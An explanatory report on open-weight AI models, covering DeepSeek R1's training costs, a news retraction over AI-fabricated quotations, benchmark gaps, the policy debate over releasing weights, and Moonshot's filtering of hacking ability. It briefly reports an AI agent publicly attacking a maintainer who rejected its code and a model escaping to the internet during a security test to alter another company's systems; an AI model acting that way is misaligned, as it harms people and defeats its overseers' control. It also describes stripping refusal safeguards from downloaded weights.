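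That estimate was $294,000, again at $2 per chip-hour. Training R1-Zero accounted for $202,000 of it, using 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours. Training R1 then took about 80 hours on the same number of chips and cost $82,000, and preparing the fine-tuning data cost another $10,000. Adding V3's cost brings the total to about $5.87 million.

"Less than $6 million" was therefore a fair estimate of the computing time for both models' main training runs, but not of what DeepSeek spent on developing R1. It left out salaries, the earlier research behind V3 and trial runs for R1 on a 30-billion-parameter model, which used other chips. The new number soon led to the opposite mistake. The subheading of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of a Nature news report, gave the cost of making R1 as $300,000, although the article explained that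 this was on top of some $6 million for the base model.

The reviewers also asked whether DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, as people at OpenAI suspected. DeepSeek replied that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, though V3's web data would have included some AI-generated text. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer who works at Hugging Face, could not rule out copying, but told Nature that other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the method suggested DeepSeek had not needed to copy. DeepSeek's account is plausible but unproven, since the company did not publish its training data. Another reviewer, Subbarao Kambhampati, still said DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers*. Developers of closed models rarely let outsiders review their methods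 like this.

### The retraction of February 2026

On 13 February 2026 Ars Technica published an article by Edwards and Kyle Orland, its senior gaming editor, about an apparent attack on a programmer by an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used charting library, had rejected a code change from the agent, and a post criticizing him by name then appeared on the agent's website. The article included quotations that it attributed to Shambaugh's blog but that he never wrote.

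404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* first reported the retraction and dated it to the same day, whereas TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) put it two days later. Ars Technica's editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, confirmed in an editor's note on 15 February that an AI tool had generated the quotations. He called their publication a "serious failure of our standards" and apologized to readers and to Shambaugh.

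Edwards took full responsibility in a post on Bluesky. He wrote that he had been working from bed with a fever and had tried an experimental AI tool to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's blog. The tool refused because the blog post described harassment, which conflicted with its content policy. Edwards then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with paraphrases that he mistook for Shambaugh's words and did not check against the original. He said that he and Orland had written the article themselves, that Orland had no part in the error, and that he had asked Ars to withdraw the article once he realized what had happened.

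Ars had changed the reporter's author page to the past tense by 28 February. In early March, Harrison Dupré confirmed in Futurism that the site had dismissed the reporter (*Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*). Ars did not comment, but promised readers a guide to how it uses AI.

The article was not about open-weight models, and the error does not show that Edwards's earlier reporting on them was wrong. Fisher said that a review of "recent work" had found no other problems, which is little evidence either way about articles from 2023 and 2024. The available accounts do not describe how Ars has covered open-weight models in 2026.

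### Chinese models and the gap to closed ones

After R1, Chinese companies took Meta's place among developers of open-weight models, and Meta later moved from Llama to Muse Spark. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), a comparison of twenty models, left out Llama 3 and Llama 4 because they trailed other laboratories' models. It included several Chinese models, most of them open-weight, which the researchers considered competitive with the best American ones.

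A wave of capable Chinese releases in the summer of 2025 prompted an American campaign for more open-weight models. The campaign's later study, *The ATOM Report* (2026), counted 118 million downloads of DeepSeek's models since July 2025, against 79 million for OpenAI, which had by then released its own open-weight models. Nvidia, the leading newer American developer, had 30.7 million since August. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because one company can download a model once and serve it to many people. For example, a model from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi reached 27.2% of the traffic counted on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, within about a month of its release, but barely showed up in the download figures.

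Chinese companies do not always release a model's weights straight away. DeepSeek published the weights of V4 Pro in April 2026, but in August it at first offered an updated version only through its service. Willison expected the weights to follow but could not confirm that they would.

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models trail by taking a model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it. On Epoch AI's combined index, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. The average gap in scores was about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?* used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found a recent lag of 2 to 3.5 months. The shortest lag was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

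The gap looks wider on tests whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. Developers may have trained their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public questions, which would make the shorter estimates too favourable. The difference could also arise because the private tests cover different skills. The comparison relied on only about 110 scores, six or seven per benchmark.

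The same analysis found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1. But the calculation from the Artificial Analysis index puts V3 nearly ten months behind in December 2024 and shows a narrower gap since then. The reasoning training that separates R1 from V3 may explain part of the disagreement. R1 was built on the same base as V3, but it appeared only 34 days after the version of o1 that it matched in mathematics. That lag of about a month on mathematics tests was a poor guide to the gap in other skills, such as recalling facts.

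Measuring how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones also leaves out price. The newsletter Interconnects describes open-weight models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. But once an open-weight model can do a task, the cost of that task falls sharply.

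## The argument over the safety of releasing weights, 2023 to 2026

Open-weight models that make a task cheaper also make it cheaper for criminals. Since 2023, researchers, companies and governments have argued about whether developers should keep some weights private for this reason. Independent accounts do not show how Ars Technica presented this argument or whom it quoted.

### The Senate letter

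On 6 June, about three months after the LLaMA leak, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg as leaders of the US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They feared that people would use LLaMA for spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment. They also wrote that Meta should have known the model would spread, given how little protection it had built into the release.

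The senators' main example was a note that pretends to be from someone's son and asks for money. ChatGPT refused to write it, but LLaMA complied. The models' safeguards did differ, though a fraudster can write such a note without any model. The senators had little evidence of harm from LLaMA itself. People had used it to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford had taken down Alpaca partly because it gave false and troubling answers. The senators' more serious cases involved other systems. People had made sexual images of real women with Stable Diffusion, an image generator with public weights, and had used ChatGPT, a closed model, for malware and fraud.

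The senators asked Meta nine questions and wanted answers by 15 June. They asked what risks Meta had assessed before the release, how it had chosen the researchers, and whether it had considered giving them access through a service it controlled. They also asked whether it had a policy on when a model was too capable to make public. They did not propose a ban, and they accepted that open models help outsiders find flaws and keep a few large companies from dominating the field.

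Meta had already defended its policy in March. A spokesperson acknowledged in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but said the policy "allows us to balance responsibility and openness". Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution replied that the leak had produced the worst outcome, because most of the public still had little access to the model while any malicious person who looked for it could get it.

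Meserole's objection could support either tighter control or a fully open release. Meta chose more openness six weeks after the senators' letter, when it offered Llama 2 to almost anyone who accepted the licence. This time it included chat versions it had trained to refuse harmful requests.

### Arguments against release

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't withdraw it as it could a closed one. Meta found this with LLaMA in March 2023. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued at the time that this was dangerous because nobody fully knew what the models could do. He compared their spread to "rolling the dice on someone discovering a genuinely dangerous feature", in a passage quoted by CyberScoop. LLaMA matters little now because people can download much better models, but a developer that misjudged a more dangerous model could not undo its release.

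Governments could still make copies harder to get or use. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, points out that people mostly rely on Hugging Face for the files or on companies such as Amazon and Google for the computers, and US law can reach both. The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that a ban would stop legitimate American users while bad actors abroad downloaded the weights anyway.

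Whether a government can keep people from running released weights depends partly on the model's size. No government could have kept a 4 GB LLaMA file off people's laptops. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). It would take about 1.6 terabytes even at 4.5 bits per parameter, so most people would need a cloud company to run it. But some of those companies are outside the United States, and MacCarthy concedes that enforcement would require cooperation with other countries, particularly China.

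Developers also can't monitor how people use a model on their own computers. A company that runs a closed model can look for misuse and close accounts, although the senators' examples of fraud with ChatGPT show that it won't catch everything. The same lack of monitoring that lets criminals use open-weight models unobserved also gives legitimate users privacy. A law firm, for example, can use one on confidential files without sending them to the developer.

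Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people with the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing. MacCarthy describes a test by Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who asked a Chinese model whose safeguards had been removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, which shows that the refusals were gone, but not that the answer was correct or more useful than published information.

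MacCarthy disagrees with people who conclude that safety rules for open-weight models are pointless, arguing that users can also remove safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them. This is only partly convincing, because a company that offers fine-tuning can inspect its customers' data and turn them away. MacCarthy argues more convincingly that developers shouldn't release a model without a safeguard just because some people will remove it.

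### Arguments for release

Researchers with a model's weights can examine its internal calculations and repeat an experiment years later, even if the developer no longer offers the model. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) gave scientific progress as a main reason to support open models and argued that this progress helps safety in the long term. A developer could instead give researchers supervised access through a service, as the senators suggested. That would prevent a leak like LLaMA's, but the developer would decide which experiments outsiders could do.

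People can also use open-weight models where a hosted service would not work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal. This is a clear benefit, but it comes from a small model and doesn't require releasing the most capable ones. In a statement on Anthropic's website, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says the company has never advocated a ban. His disagreement with supporters of open weights is therefore mainly about the most capable models.

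Another argument concerns competition. Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter that compares open-weight models to open source software, on which generations of American companies built their products. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules against open-weight models would favour closed models in the United States and let other countries lead in open ones.

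Companies on both sides have money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies were warning officials about powerful open-weight models, and noted that developers of closed models would benefit from more scrutiny of their rivals. Nvidia, which has campaigned for open models, sells the chips that run them. These interests are a reason to check each company's claims, but they do not show which are wrong.

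Supporters also hope that open weights will spread power more widely. In *Thoughts on AI safety*, Willison (2023) objected to control of the technology by "just a few giant companies", but asked whether the risks of misuse might outweigh the benefits of openness. Releasing weights reduces a developer's power but doesn't remove it, because few companies can afford to train a leading model, and those that do can attach conditions to its use. For example, Lambert notes that Kimi K3's licence requires a separate agreement with companies that sell access to the model and pass a $20 million revenue threshold.

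### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed comparing these risks by marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to that from closed models, web search and other existing tools. They objected that studies often showed that a model could help with something harmful without accounting for what people could already do. If a fraudster can write 100 convincing letters a day with existing tools and 110 with a new open-weight model, only the extra 10 count towards the model's marginal risk.

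The method has six steps. An analyst identifies a threat, assesses how serious it already is, and establishes what defences exist. The analyst then examines the evidence that open models make the threat worse, considers how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions behind the result.

Kapoor and colleagues applied this to the automated search for software flaws. Attackers could already find flaws with programs that feed software large amounts of unusual input, and defenders used the same programs to find and fix flaws first. There was little evidence that open models gave attackers much more, and defenders could use the models too. The researchers therefore considered the marginal risk low at the time, though they recognized that better models could change this. They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people, because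 open image generators had made these easier to produce and defences were weak. On this analysis, the senators had a stronger case against Stable Diffusion than against LLaMA.

For most kinds of misuse, the researchers found too little evidence to determine the marginal risk, so it could be small or large. The method can also understate the risk of repeated releases, because each new model is compared with existing tools, including the models released before it. If ten releases in a row each made attackers 5% more effective, no single release would look alarming, but together they would make attackers 63% more effective.

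### Washington's decisions in 2024 and 2026

The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) also used marginal risk in its July 2024 report on open weights, which President Joe Biden had requested in an executive order the previous October. Fortune (2024) reported the main conclusion, that the government did not need to restrict the release of weights "right now". The NTIA recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence on the risks and be ready to act if they grew. This advice fitted the evidence of 2024, but it depended on the government continuing to test new models.

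The Trump administration set up a system for reviewing AI models in 2026. An executive order of 2 June encourages developers to give the government early access to advanced models but does not require it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Three people familiar with the policy said the reviews would not cover open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). At a meeting on 4 August, officials told companies they were considering whether to include open-weight models (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*).

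MacCarthy criticizes the exemption with an example from Meta. During a security test, the closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, 1.2, which would have exempted it from review. The exemption is hard to defend in such a case, since publishing a model's weights does not make it safer. If open-weight models are exempt because they are less capable, the government could instead set a capability threshold that exempts weaker models but still covers any open-weight model as dangerous as the leading closed ones.

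Officials also considered sanctions and a trade blacklist against Chinese developers of open-weight models, and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with them. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarizes New York Times reporting, says that after technology companies objected, the administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. The immediate dispute was about Kimi K3, which a White House official accused Moonshot of improving by distilling an Anthropic model. The decision was therefore about trade and competition at least as much as misuse. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that the government had still not blacklisted the Chinese developers by mid-October.

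### Kimi K3.1 Pro and filtered training data

Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 4 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported that the company said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

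During development, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at hacking. Maier explains that the company traced this to security material in its general training data and security exercises among the model's practice tasks. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It also measured a version trained without these cuts, so the effect of the filtering can be seen by comparison.

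The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its choosing on the target. The scores below come from Maier and from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without filtering (not released) | 90.5% |
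| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still scored 47.7 points higher than Kimi K3. Without filtering, it would have scored 57.2 points higher, so filtering prevented only about a sixth of the improvement. This is probably because much of hacking consists of reading code closely and testing ideas about it, which the model also learns from ordinary programming. Filtering may work better for dangerous knowledge that has less in common with useful skills.

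An attacker could also make up for some of the loss by trying more often. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 43% for the released model and 54% for the unfiltered version. The released model would then solve 94% of the tasks in five attempts, more than the unfiltered version did in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less than this, but nobody can limit the number of attempts on a downloaded copy.

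Filtering has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because a model that refuses still has the skill, while a model that never learned it would have to be taught. Moonshot's comparison does not show how much work that teaching would take, because it covers only the model as released, not versions that others have trained further.

The score of 81% looks less worrying when the release is judged by marginal risk. DeepSeek's open-weight model had already scored higher, and Moonshot said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. But an open-weight model is riskier than a closed one that is equally good at hacking, because the developer of a closed model can watch for attacks and cut off the attacker. Moonshot's rule also allows open-weight models to become better at hacking whenever closed ones do.

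The score is also a poor guide to how dangerous the model would be in practice. In tests published by NIST, the US standards agency, Kimi K3 never ran arbitrary code on a target in 41 tries, while the most capable models succeeded in 20 on average. Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, so the results depend heavily on the test.

Moonshot argued that open-weight models also help defenders, particularly those who maintain old software that rarely gets a security check. Filtering makes the models less useful to defenders, because they need many of the same skills as attackers to find a flaw and judge how urgently it needs fixing.
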